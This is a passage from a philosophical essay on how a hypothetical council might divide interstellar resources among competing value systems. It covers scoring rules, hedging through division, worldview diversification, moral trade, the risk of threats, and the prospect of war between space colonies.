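For short-term predictions, the council could use a *scoring rule*, which penalizes forecasters according to how far off they were. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 10 percent chance that V will refuse an inspection this year. Reporting 10 percent gives an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. Reporting 60 percent raises it to 0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.6², or 0.34. Forecasters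 therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and an honest forecaster isn't penalized heavily when an unlikely danger fails to appear. But a group that hopes to gain a whole galaxy may willingly accept the penalty for a bad forecast.

Costs also fall hardest on people who have little to lose. The possible safeguards against harmful cascades that Kuran and Sunstein discuss include product defamation laws, which let producers sue over false claims about their goods. Cattle ranchers used a Texas law of this kind to sue Oprah Winfrey over a 1996 programme about mad cow disease. She won, but a critic with less money might have kept quiet. V's dissenters would be in that position, and they may be the only people who have seen its prisons from the inside. The council could exempt them from any stake and punish only deliberate fabrication, though V's richer enemies would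 then try to make their accusations through dissenters.

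## Dividing resources among value systems as a hedge

So far, the council has judged V as if it were the only applicant. In practice, dozens of groups would want star systems, and the council might not know which to believe, even with every safeguard against exaggeration. It could give many of them a share instead of trusting one with everything, as an investor who can't tell which company will succeed buys stock in several.

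### What division does to value and to cruelty

Suppose each value system has a 50% chance of being right, and resources do good only when allocated to a system that is right. If one system gets everything, the result is either 1 (the best possible) or 0, so the expected value is 0.5.

Now suppose the council divides the resources equally among a hundred systems, each with an independent, even chance of being right. About half the resources will go to systems that are right. If value is linear in resources, the expected value is still 0.5. But if value rises with the square root of resources, half of them bring √0.5, or about 0.71. Division helps in the second case because the first stars add the most value, so reliably getting half of them is worth more than an even chance of getting them all.

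If each value system has an independent 1 percent chance of turning cruel, dividing the cosmos among more of them leaves the expected cruel share at 1 percent but raises the chance that at least one turns cruel. With a hundred systems, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

| Equal, independent shares | Expected value, square-root scale | Expected value, linear scale | Expected cruel share | Chance of some cruelty |
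|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 percent | 63 percent |

Going from ten shares to a hundred adds little to the gain but accounts for most of the added risk. On these assumptions, a council that wants a hedge should divide the resources among far fewer than a hundred owners.

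People who count any cruel place as a catastrophe will oppose a division of resources that allows even a few. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* warns that settling space always carries some risk of dystopia, because more computing power means more ability to create suffering. The title refers to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Anyone who thinks fanatics could cause astronomical suffering with 1 percent of the cosmos has a similar reason to object.

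Someone who only adds up the victims will be indifferent between dividing and not dividing, since the expected number is the same. Someone who most fears a universe with no refuge from cruelty should favour division, because a single owner has a 1 percent chance of making everything cruel, while the chance that a hundred independent owners all turn cruel is 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

The council could also keep the hedge and make each share safer. If an enforced ban on torture cut each system's chance of turning cruel to 0.01 percent, the chance of some cruelty across a hundred shares would be 1 percent, the same as with one unsupervised owner.

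### When the errors are correlated

Both results depend on the systems making their mistakes independently. If all hundred rest on one assumption and are right or wrong together, the expected value on the square-root scale falls back to 0.5, so dividing resources brings no gain. The chance of some cruelty also falls back to 1 percent, but any cruelty would then be everywhere.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose the hundred systems belong to four families, and the members of each family are right or wrong together. A hundred shares then behave like four, with an expected value of about 0.67 and a 4 percent chance of some cruelty. The council should therefore count families rather than the individual systems named in the treaty.

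Families of value systems can also split, since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people who reflect in different ways to reach very different moral views. Groups that look alike at the signing could make quite different mistakes a million years later, which would improve the hedge but also give them more to disagree about.

### Dividing when value is linear

On the linear scale, giving all resources to one value system and dividing them among a hundred have the same expected value only because every system is equally likely to be right. If one system is slightly more credible, or if slightly more is at stake under it, maximising expected value means giving it all the resources.

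Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with Jane, the donor from their bargaining example. This time, she has 60 percent confidence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40 percent confidence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she spends *d* percent of the money on deworming, the expected value is 260 + 0.8*d*, which is highest when *d* is 100. The soup kitchens therefore get nothing, even though she is nearly undecided between the theories. They suspect most people would want her to split the money.

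Minimax regret does recommend a split. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* considers two causes whose value per dollar is unknown. Suppose a dollar does between 0 and 3 units of good in cause A and between 0 and 1 in cause B, and a fraction *x* of the money goes to A. If A is worth 3 and B nothing, the loss compared with the best allocation is 3(1 − *x*). If B is worth 1 and A nothing, the loss is *x*. The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when *x* is 0.75, so each cause gets money in proportion to the most good a dollar might do there.

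But the post admits that people have to make up these upper limits, and in the council's case an advocate could raise one by telling a grander story. A reader also questioned whether anyone should be averse to risk when helping others. For example, someone might have to choose between a 60 percent chance of helping two people and the certainty of helping one of them, picked by a coin toss. Someone averse enough to risk would take the certainty, yet both people would prefer the gamble, which gives each of them a 60 percent chance of help instead of 50. This is a good objection to splitting resources merely to avoid a bad result when value is linear in resources. It has less force if the council can't put the theories on one scale, because the council then has no expected value to maximise.

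### How large each share should be

Some large donors already divide money according to their credence in different views. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, calls this worldview diversification. A worldview in this sense includes beliefs about how to do good as well as about what is good. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016), by the grantmaker's co-founder, uses chickens as an example. Some people think chickens hardly matter compared with humans, while others think they matter at least 1 to 10 percent as much.

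Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews that currently guide the funder's grants. One focuses on measurable improvements in people's lives, one on global catastrophes, one on scientific progress, and one on animals as well as humans. It argues that there may be no neutral scale for comparing these worldviews. Even if there were, each has a limited number of excellent projects, so spreading the money would avoid funding poor projects in one area while good ones in another went unfunded. It concedes that a donor who knew which worldview was best should fund only that one.

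Only part of this applies to the council. Coefficient Giving also values being able to move its money when its views change, as they have a good deal in a decade. The council can't reallocate resources if its ruling lasts, so it has more reason than a donor to hedge and to get the shares right the first time.

The philosopher Harry Lloyd has turned the practice into a theory. As *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* summarises it, people divide their resources among the moral theories they find credible, and each share is used as its theory recommends. A council with 1 percent confidence in V's aims would give V only a small share, and V's holders couldn't enlarge it by claiming that more was at stake. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a charity that claims to save souls from hell could otherwise take all of a donor's money even if the donor thought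 the claim very unlikely to be true. The drawback is that a theory gets no extra resources when its stakes really are enormous.

Splitting resources literally can also waste them. In another of their examples, a flood threatens 10 giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, splitting the bricks between the shafts kills them all, and doing nothing saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Under one theory, all the animals count equally, and under the other, a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. If each theory's delegate controlled half the bricks and used them on the shaft that theory favours, every animal would die. Doing nothing is better than a coin toss between the shafts under both theories, so the delegates would agree to leave the bricks alone. The council would face the same problem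 with anything that works only when it is whole, such as a shield around a planet.

Dividing by population gives V's holders the full tenth, and dividing by power gives them whatever they could seize. Both methods have the same advantages and drawbacks as they did as baselines, but as hedges they differ in how many views they include. Suppose that one person in 10,000 holds the correct view. If everyone gets an equal share, that view is guaranteed a small share. If ten rulers hold all the power, and each is as likely as anyone else to hold the correct view, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.1 percent. Dividing by credence can reserve a share for aims that have no voters or armies behind them, such as animal welfare, but the council would assign the credences and might give V none.

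### Moral trade

Shares can change after the council sets them. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) argues that when worldviews hold fixed shares and don't trade, they may miss changes that all of them would welcome. The post says trading could probably fix this, but it calls such fixes "hacks" and suggests the approach may have a deeper fault. Even so, the fix could be very valuable.

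*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its example, Victoria wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul wants to reduce poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

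Much larger bargains may be possible in space. Suppose one group wants a pleasant society in the Milky Way and another wants as many happy people as possible, no matter where. Each begins with half the stars in every galaxy. The second group could trade its half of the Milky Way for the first group's half of every other galaxy. The first group would then have the whole Milky Way, and the second would have all but one 20-billionth of all stars, up from half. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trades of this kind are the most likely way to reach a future close to the best possible, because easily satisfied views need so few resources.

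Two views can also share the same resources. If one values only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, a society of blissful, wise people could be good by both standards. If each view is linear and would otherwise control half the stars, sharing is worthwhile only if the shared use of each star achieves, by each view's standards, more than half the value of the best use. Achieving 80 percent for both would be a great improvement on dividing the stars, but 51 percent would hardly be worth negotiating.

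Moorhouse and MacAskill expect gains from trade between linear views to be small, because the most efficient way to produce one very specific good will rarely produce much of another. Views that look alike can be especially hard to reconcile. For example, two groups that both care about worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

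Linear aims may also become more common as people get richer, because people who have everything else they want will spend additional wealth on whatever they never tire of. A treaty could therefore be easier to agree before everyone is rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess, very roughly, that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear aims as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists might get closer to 1 percent of the distant galaxies than 0.1 percent, because most other people would be willing to sell their shares.

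V might be a better trading partner than its doctrine suggests. If its holders need one world for their temples and insist on punishing only the wrongdoers under their own rule, a small territory satisfies both demands as fully as a large one. Other groups could buy most of V's tenth with something its holders value more, such as worlds closer to Earth, and there would be fewer prisoners. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) recommends a related bargain, in which people who want to reduce suffering let others pursue their plans for space in exchange for stronger protections against future suffering. With V, such a bargain could include a ban on torture.

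These trades require trust, which Ord divides into two kinds. *Factual trust* is confidence that the other side is keeping the agreement. Victoria could ask what Paul has been eating, but the council might wait millions of years for news of V's courts. Ord suggests that both parties deposit money that they lose if they cheat, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break. *Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Paul might have been about to give up meat, and V's leaders might demand a galaxy for not building prisons they no longer wanted.

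### How threats could outweigh the gains

V's leaders could go further and threaten to build prisons they don't want unless somebody pays them. The more groups hold shares and bargain with each other, the more opportunities there are for such extortion. It does damage even when nobody carries out a threat, because the people most worried about suffering would pay the most to prevent it and might lose most of their resources.

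MacAskill (2025) estimates in *Better Futures* how much value is lost when people carry out their threats. If they devote 1 percent of all resources to making things as bad as possible and the rest to making things as good as possible, and good and bad things count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1, or 98 percent of the best possible. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100, which is worse than nothing. MacAskill tentatively weights bad things 4 to 10 times as much, which gives 95 to 89 percent. Even with equal weights, the two-point loss is larger than the one point that each of two linear views would gain by sharing a society that gave each 51 percent instead of 50.

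How much threats matter therefore depends on which moral view is correct. For each possibility, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether trade would lead to a "mostly great" future, one at least half as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve. The table gives their judgments, assuming that people who hold the correct view have some resources to trade with.

| The correct moral view | If a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats | If nobody carries out threats |
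|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, bad things are subtracted from good ones first, and they count about equally | Mostly great future likely | Likely |
| The same, but bad things count much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Good and bad things have separate tallies, each with a limit of similar size | Unlikely, since both limits are probably reached and cancel out | Likely |
| Separate tallies, with a limit only on the good | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing | Likely |
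| No ceiling, and bad things count about equally | Unlikely unless other views can share its resources | The same |
| No ceiling, and bad things count much more | Unlikely | Unlikely unless other views can share its resources |

On the first view, some threats are tolerable because a civilisation spread across galaxies produces far more good than it needs to reach the ceiling, even after subtracting a few atrocities. This reasoning fails if good and bad are tallied separately.

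The outlook in the right-hand column is much better, so Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even at considerable sacrifice. That may be difficult. The law already forbids many kinds of extortion, but as MacAskill notes, it's legal to ask someone for money and truthfully say that a refusal would make you sad. A group that has edited its own desires could use the same excuse for a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill also admit that they haven't studied threats in depth, and that little has been published on them, partly because writing about extortion might encourage it.

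In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will have an expected value of 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. Trade is one reason his guess isn't lower. He is more confident that the figure is above 1 percent, but that claim excludes risks of astronomical suffering. A suffering-focused member of the council can't ignore those risks, and so has much less reason to welcome trade in star systems.

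### Whether dispersed civilisations would fight

The owners of a divided cosmos might also go to war. In 2018, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that settling space could lead to catastrophic conflict, drawing on Thomas Hobbes's view that people fight when no authority stands over them. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Avoiding a catastrophic war in space would require a "Leviathan", an authority strong enough to keep order.
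2. Nobody could create one that worked between the stars.
3. Therefore, if people settle space, they can't rule out such a war.

Torres supports the second step by predicting that settlers on different worlds will evolve, or redesign themselves, into species that barely understand each other. Laws and messages would take too long to travel between worlds, and the settlers' weapons might be too powerful for deterrence to work. One colony might adopt an extreme form of negative utilitarianism and try to end suffering by killing everyone who can suffer. The political scientist Daniel Deudney also warns in *Dark Skies* that settlers able to steer asteroids could bombard Earth with them. If a treaty sent each value system to its own stars, the diversity Torres fears would exist from the beginning.

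The post replies that the conclusion shows only that a war is possible, and that isolation might make one less likely. Colonies that don't compete for the same resources, and rarely hear from each other, have little to fight about. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Milan Ćirković's reply to Torres, adds that an invader would have to carry everything across interstellar space, while the defenders would be at home and could destroy whatever the invader came to steal. It would be easier to take one of the billions of undefended stars. A weapon that destroyed the Milky Way by tearing its stars apart would need the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns.

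Ćirković also objects to treating diversity as the danger. The Inquisition, the Holocaust and Stalin's purges were attempts to impose uniformity. If different ways of life inevitably led to war, the same reasoning would justify suppressing them on Earth, where enemies can reach each other much more easily.

This argument is persuasive about wars for plunder but weaker about wars over ideas. Ćirković expects those to be rare, partly because believers could spread their doctrine more easily by radio. But V's neighbours might attack to free its prisoners, which a broadcast wouldn't do. The advantage that protects peaceful worlds from invasion would also protect V's prisons from rescue. If Ćirković is right, the council should worry less about interstellar war and more about cruelty that nobody can stop.

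### Signs that a hedge is false

A treaty that divides resources among a hundred owners can still leave the future depending on one of them if owners can conquer each other's shares. If each owner has a 1 percent chance of trying to take everything and succeeding, the chance that one does is about 63 percent. If a conqueror is as likely to be right as anyone else, the expected value on the square-root scale falls from 0.71 to about 0.58. If conquerors are never right, it falls to about 0.26, roughly half the expected value of choosing a single owner at random. The council should therefore find out whether a small share could survive an attack by a large one before it relies on a division.

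The owners might also share an error that nobody has noticed. A hundred groups could differ about God, art and government, yet all treat animals as property. Or they could all get moral advice from copies of one AI system, so that a flaw in it would mislead them all. The council could ask what single discovery would show that every owner is wrong. If someone can name a plausible one, the council should look for an applicant who disagrees with the owners on that point, even if the applicant is unpopular.

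Finally, shares may be too small to matter. The square-root calculation assumed that about half the systems would be right. If only one in a hundred is, choosing a single owner at random has an expected value of 0.01 on either scale. Equal shares leave this at 0.01 on the linear scale. On the square-root scale they raise it to 0.1, since √0.01 is 0.1, so the hedge is still worth having, though it loses nine-tenths of the value. An aim that needs a minimum amount of territory may get nothing from a smaller share.

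The council should therefore ask each group for the smallest share that would let it do what it values most, and check the answer, because every group has a reason to exaggerate. For V, 1 percent of the stars keeps the culture alive and averts the war. Offering a few barren systems with nowhere to build a temple would also count as including V, but V's holders might go to war over that offer as readily as over a refusal.
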